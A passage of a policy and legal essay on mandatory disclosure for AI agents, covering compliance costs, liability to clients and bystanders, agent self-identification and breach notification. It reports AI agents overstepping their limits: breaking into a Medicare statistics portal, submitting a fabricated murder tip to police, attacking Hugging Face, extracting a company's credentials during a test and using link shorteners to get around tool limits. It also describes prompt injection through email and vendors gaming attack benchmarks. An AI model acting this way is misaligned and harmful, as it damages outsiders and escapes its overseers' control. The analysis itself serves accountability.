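The main argument for a mandate is that voluntary disclosure leaves too many gaps, as the AI Agent Index found. A duty that applied to every vendor would let buyers compare agents. It would also reduce the commercial disadvantage of candour, because a vendor with a frank system card would no longer be competing with vendors that disclose nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked senators at the September hearing to require developers to disclose their incident logs as well. Those logs would begin to show how often agents meet real attacks, which is the figure the accountant most needs.

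The most obvious objection to requiring disclosures is their cost. If testing and documenting an agent costs $300,000 a year, a vendor with 5,000 subscribers at $40 a month would spend 12.5% of its $2.4 million annual revenue on compliance, while a vendor with five million subscribers at the same price would spend about 0.01%. The large vendor might welcome a rule that drove out small competitors. SB 53 avoids this by exempting smaller companies from most duties, but a small company's agent can leak a tax file just as easily. A better threshold might combine the number of users with what the agent can do, so that a small vendor would have to report if its agent moves money but not if it only searches recipes.

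A mandate could also produce more boilerplate. The SEC discourages generic risk factors, yet prospectuses remain very long, and a vendor's lawyers would have the same reason as those who write prospectuses to list every conceivable danger. Lawmakers could reduce this by requiring facts in a fixed format: the test, the number of attempts, the results, the incidents and what changed since the last edition. Few users would read these disclosures, but security teams, insurers and journalists could compare them. Vendors could still choose easy tests, so the format would need to include at least one test that all of them had to run.

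A standard test can falsely reassure people, as one did with cigarettes. In 1967, the FTC began measuring tar and nicotine with a machine that smoked every brand the same way. Companies added tiny holes to filters, which let in air and lowered the machine's readings. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips and inhaled more deeply, so "low tar" cigarettes often gave them much more tar than the official number suggested. The FTC did not withdraw its support for the method until 2008.

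An attack success rate could mislead in the same way if vendors trained their agents to resist the official attacks. The remedy is to keep some attacks secret and replace them often, which Anthropic already has to do when its models outgrow a benchmark. Human approval could also give false comfort. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry group, acknowledges that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". A form that gave vendors credit just for having approval prompts would make this worse.

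Detailed disclosures may also help attackers, especially if they include working attacks. SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect cybersecurity, but they have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An agent law could set the same rules. Even attack success rates alone might help criminals find the weakest product. But a criminal can already subscribe to an agent for $40 a month and attack it until something works, while the accountant lacks the skill and time to do this.

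If Congress required disclosure, it would have to decide how the requirement affects lawsuits. SB 53 states that its duties do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". If a federal statute lacked such a provision and barred state "requirements" about AI warnings, a vendor could argue that it owed the accountant no warning beyond the official form.

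## What disclosures do for people who never agreed to the agent

Even an excellent official form would not warn the accountant's client, who would never see it. A warning prevents harm by giving its reader a choice, such as whether to connect a mailbox, and the client has no such choice. The client benefits only if the accountant reads the warning and acts on it for the client's sake.

The accountant may have little financial reason to do that. Suppose the agent saves $3,000 of work a year and has a 45% chance of leaking a client's file in that time, which is roughly what a 0.3% attack success rate implies if one email in 100 is malicious. If a leak costs $18,000, the expected loss is $8,100 a year. An accountant who expects to bear that loss will switch the agent off, but one who expects the client to bear it is $3,000 a year better off keeping it on, even after reading and believing the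 whole support page. Conscience and the fear of losing clients may still lead them to switch it off.

### Three incidents with no user to warn

In three well-known incidents of 2026, the agents were running inside the companies that built them, so there was no customer to read a warning.

Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents released to parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the safeguards typical of public models. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test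 file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, and then used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw in the government server on 15 September, at least 34 days after OpenAI learned of it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Sam Altman met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September and did not mention the breach. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

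Nobody had warned Services Australia beforehand. OpenAI had told the public in general terms that AI could carry out cyberattacks, and that it tested its own models under close monitoring. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI also deliberately left safeguards off models while training and experimenting with them. But the agency needed to know that its own portal had a flaw, and it would not have learned that even if it had known all of this.

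In the second incident, the Philadelphia police received a false tip about an unsolved murder at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent it while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote as a witness who did not exist, recalling "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the web page and asking the police to get in touch. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

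The police website flagged the tip as spam, and homicide detectives never received it. Officials did not explain why the site flagged it, so this may have been luck. A false tip that got through could waste detectives' time, raise a family's hopes or cast suspicion on an innocent person who fit the description.

Anthropic sells access to Haiku 4.5, but in this case it was running the model itself. It had published a system card for the model and support pages for customers, neither of which gave the police any reason to doubt a tip from the public. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

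Experimental OpenAI agents also carried out the third incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta's complaint describes hundreds of them working together for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI had publicly warned about AI-powered hacking, but it had not warned Hugging Face that it was a target, and its assurances about secure testing suggested that Hugging Face would not be one.

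On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the attack under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January. Under that section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

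The statute removes an excuse, but LASST must still prove its allegation that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone else to. OpenAI can answer that it did not know what its agents were doing. The court may have to decide whether knowingly running agents capable of hacking is enough. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes the order LASST wants. The order might protect the next target, but it would not compensate Hugging Face, which is not the plaintiff.

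Outsiders cannot avoid these risks by staying away from AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has an entry on a company whose domain name happened to match a fictional target's in an Anthropic cybersecurity evaluation. Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's production data.

### The client's claims against the vendor

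Contract terms generally bind only the people who accept them, so the $240 cap, arbitration clause and class-action waiver in the accountant's contract do not apply to the client. But the client usually can't enforce the vendor's promises either. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), an employee claimed that her employer's payroll company had helped to underpay her. California's Supreme Court held that she could not sue the payroll company for breaking its contract with her employer, because the purpose of that contract was to help the employer. An agent vendor would make the same argument about a subscription that helps an accountant sort email.

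Product liability can extend to bystanders. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car allegedly lost its drive shaft and hit an oncoming vehicle. California's Supreme Court allowed the people in the other vehicle to sue the manufacturer, reasoning that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers because, unlike buyers, they have no chance to inspect the product. The couple the Tesla hit in *Benavides* were also bystanders.

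A warning can count against a bystander who never saw it. Sellers must warn the people who can reduce the danger, and for an email agent that is usually the user. Suppose an accountant's email agent causes a client to lose money. If a court finds that the vendor warned the accountant adequately, the client's failure-to-warn claim fails too. The client's design claim is stronger than the accountant's, because the client did not click "Allow" or ignore any advice. But the economic loss rule would probably defeat both of the client's claims, because the client lost only money.

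Suppose instead that the hijacked agent turned off the accountant's heating, and the pipes froze and burst, causing $18,000 of damage to a neighbour's flat. That is property damage, so the rule does not apply. If the neighbour won and the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the accountant and one-third on the vendor, the vendor would owe $6,000 in Florida, where each defendant pays only its own share. In California, the neighbour could collect the full $18,000 from the vendor, which would then have to try to recover $12,000 from the accountant.

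This law would help the outsiders in the three incidents less. Strict product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and an experimental agent in a company's own test is neither sold nor distributed. A victim would have to sue for negligence, under hacking law or on similar grounds. The defendant would at least be obvious, because the developer was also the user.

A negligence claim does not require a sale, but here too US courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit who could sue if financial loss alone were enough. A court can make an exception when the parties have a special relationship, but the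 vendor does not know that the client exists. In *Goonewardene*, the court also refused to impose a duty of care on the payroll company, noting that the employee could recover from her employer.

### The claim against the accountant

The client has a much better claim against the accountant, or against the firm if one supplied the agent. Accountants have a contract with their clients and a professional duty to handle clients' files with reasonable care, and the economic loss rule does not usually bar a client's claim against a professional. In California, section 1714.46 would also stop the accountant from blaming the agent's autonomy, because the section covers those who use AI as well as those who develop it.

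The vendor's support page could be the client's best evidence. If the page included advice against using the agent with other people's personal information, the client can argue that a careful accountant would have followed it. The warning may therefore help the client get compensation even though it didn't prevent the loss. It also helps the vendor by making the accountant look more to blame than the vendor.

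Winning would still take effort. An individual can claim at most $12,500 in California's small-claims courts, so the client would have to give up $5,500 of the claim or sue in an ordinary court, probably with a lawyer. The accountant's insurer might settle if the policy covers losses caused by AI.

A client in the European Union could also claim compensation under data-protection law, which covers both financial loss and distress when an organisation breaks the rules on handling personal data. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must prove its security was appropriate. The accountant would be the main defendant because they decided how to use the file. A vendor that only processes data for the accountant is liable if it breaches its own duties or acts outside the accountant's instructions, and an agent that obeys a stranger's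 email has arguably acted outside them.

### How an indemnity sends the cost back

Suppose the client gets past these obstacles and a court orders the vendor to pay $18,000. Under an indemnity like Anthropic's, the accountant would have to reimburse the vendor. The client loses nothing, but the accountant pays for a model flaw that only the vendor could have fixed.

The indemnity protects the vendor less when the user cannot cover the loss. If the accountant can pay only $5,000, the client would recover $5,000 by suing the accountant but $18,000 by suing the vendor. The vendor could then collect only $5,000 from the accountant and would bear the remaining $13,000. Outsiders may therefore recover more by suing the vendor, even when the contract puts the whole loss on the user.

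Vendors can argue that the user gave the agent access to the client's files and will be more careful if mistakes are expensive. This argument is reasonable when the user was reckless, but less persuasive when the vendor's safeguards failed. California courts have often refused to read a general indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence. If vendors could always pass these losses on to users, they would have less reason to spend money on protecting outsiders.

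### Agents that identify themselves

Some disclosures could reach outsiders directly. The simplest is for an agent to identify itself to the websites and people it deals with. For 21 of its 30 agents, the AI Agent Index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six instead presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers.

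ChatGPT agent was the only agent in the Index that cryptographically signed its requests. It signed them with OpenAI's private key, and websites could verify the signature with the public key OpenAI had published. Another bot could identify itself as ChatGPT agent, but it could not produce the signature.

A label would have helped the Philadelphia police, whose website could have used it to reject tips from AI agents or mark them for checking. It would not have fixed the flaw in the Medicare portal, but Services Australia could have used it to trace the intruder and complain. To make that possible, the label must lead to a contact address that someone at the vendor monitors and a session number the vendor can use to find the right log. An agent that has escaped from a test may not carry its label, so identification works best for agents that are behaving more or less as intended.

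Websites can also use labels to block agents for commercial reasons. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser disguised an AI agent's shopping as a person's. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. A vendor that labels its agents may lose access to websites that a competitor's disguised agents can still visit, which is a good argument for making labels compulsory.

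Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. California's older bot law covers only bots that deceive people to sell something or influence a vote, so it would not have applied to the murder tip.

None of this would help the client, because the agent sent its email to the fraudster. The accountant would have to make the disclosure, by asking the client's permission before letting an agent read the client's mail. The client could then refuse or find another accountant. Many clients would agree without much thought, but this is the only disclosure here that would give them a choice before the leak.

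### Telling the people affected

After a leak, the most valuable disclosure is a quick message to the victim. If the client hears within hours that a stranger has the tax file, they can warn the bank and freeze their credit, which is free in the United States, possibly before the fraudster uses the details. A message that arrives three months later mostly explains losses that have already happened.

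The three incidents went badly by this standard. The table uses local dates.

| Outsider | Incident | Developer found it | Developer told the outsider | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| Hugging Face | July | When Hugging Face reported it | Not applicable | Not applicable |

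Most of the delay in the first two cases came before the developers had noticed anything. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a duty to notify promptly would not have shortened that part of the delay unless OpenAI had also monitored those runs better. But OpenAI then took 29 days to send its email, compared with Anthropic's nine. It had wanted to finish its investigation first, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short message identifying the vulnerable page would have let Services Australia start work while OpenAI finished investigating.

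Existing notification laws mainly cover personal data. EU organisations normally have 72 hours to report a personal data breach to a regulator, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. California generally gives businesses 30 days to notify residents. These rules could well apply to the client's tax file, but the duty to tell the client would fall mainly on the accountant, who might not know about the leak. The vendor may be the first to see a suspicious action in its logs, without knowing whose file was involved. A workable rule would require the vendor to alert the accountant quickly, with enough detail for the accountant to identify and warn the client.

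Requiring notice of every odd action would produce more messages than anyone could read. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the false tip and cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tools. A website owner may need to know about an incident like the false tip within a day but never need to hear about the link shortening.

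Public incident reports are for outsiders who do not yet know that they might be affected. Anthropic published its report two days after telling the Philadelphia police. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That protects the organisations, but the people behind them learn little. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. If an agent had used a real person's details on one of these forms, that person could not have found out from an anonymised report.

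Public records also depend heavily on who chooses to contribute. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a 2026 list, took 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. It cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If other developers adopted similar criteria, outsiders could begin to compare the companies.

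### A public risk statement

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic's prospectus covers the risks AI poses to its shareholders but not the risks its products pose to everyone else. He proposes that Anthropic also file a "Public Risk Statement". He and Oxfam have built a register of 103 AI risks that ranks them by severity and records who was harmed and whether remedies are ready. A public statement could use a similar approach.

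Chakravorti's first concern is human oversight. The statement would have to identify the people who supervise the AI and show that they have enough time, access to records and power to override its decisions. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He also thinks investors should want this information, because they may eventually bear the cost of harm to outsiders.

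Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests with a wider public benefit. Delaware law already requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served those materially affected by their conduct. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

The proposal covers too much. Chakravorti's examples of people whose harms are missing from the prospectus include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic content. These harms are serious, but Anthropic's agents didn't cause them. A company can't usefully account for everything AI does to anybody, and an attempt might be as long as the prospectus. It would be more practical to cover only what the company's own agents did to outsiders, including in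 tests. That would include the false murder tip and, if the company learned of it, the client's stolen tax file.

Even then, it would be difficult to prove that the agent caused the fraud, and the vendor could reasonably doubt it, because the client's tax number could have leaked from any of several places. The vendor could instead leave out the losses and report how many files its agents had sent to the wrong people, which it is more likely to find in its logs. But a company can learn very little from logs about whether workers are losing their skills, so a statement limited to what it can prove would omit much of what Chakravorti most wants to know.

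The company's lawyers would also object to a sentence such as "our agents sent 40 people's tax files to strangers", because it would invite 40 claims, and they would probably push for vaguer wording. Anthropic already expects opponents to use its public statements against it. Yet some of those 40 people may have valid claims they don't know about, so the risk of litigation is partly a sign that the statement informs people who were harmed. The company could reduce this risk by reporting totals without names, as long as it also told each victim privately.

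Filing the statement under Delaware's existing rules would not give outsiders a way to enforce it. Those rules require a company to send its report to shareholders, and only large shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. To bring such a suit at a listed company of Anthropic's size, the accountant's client would need to own about $2 million of its shares.
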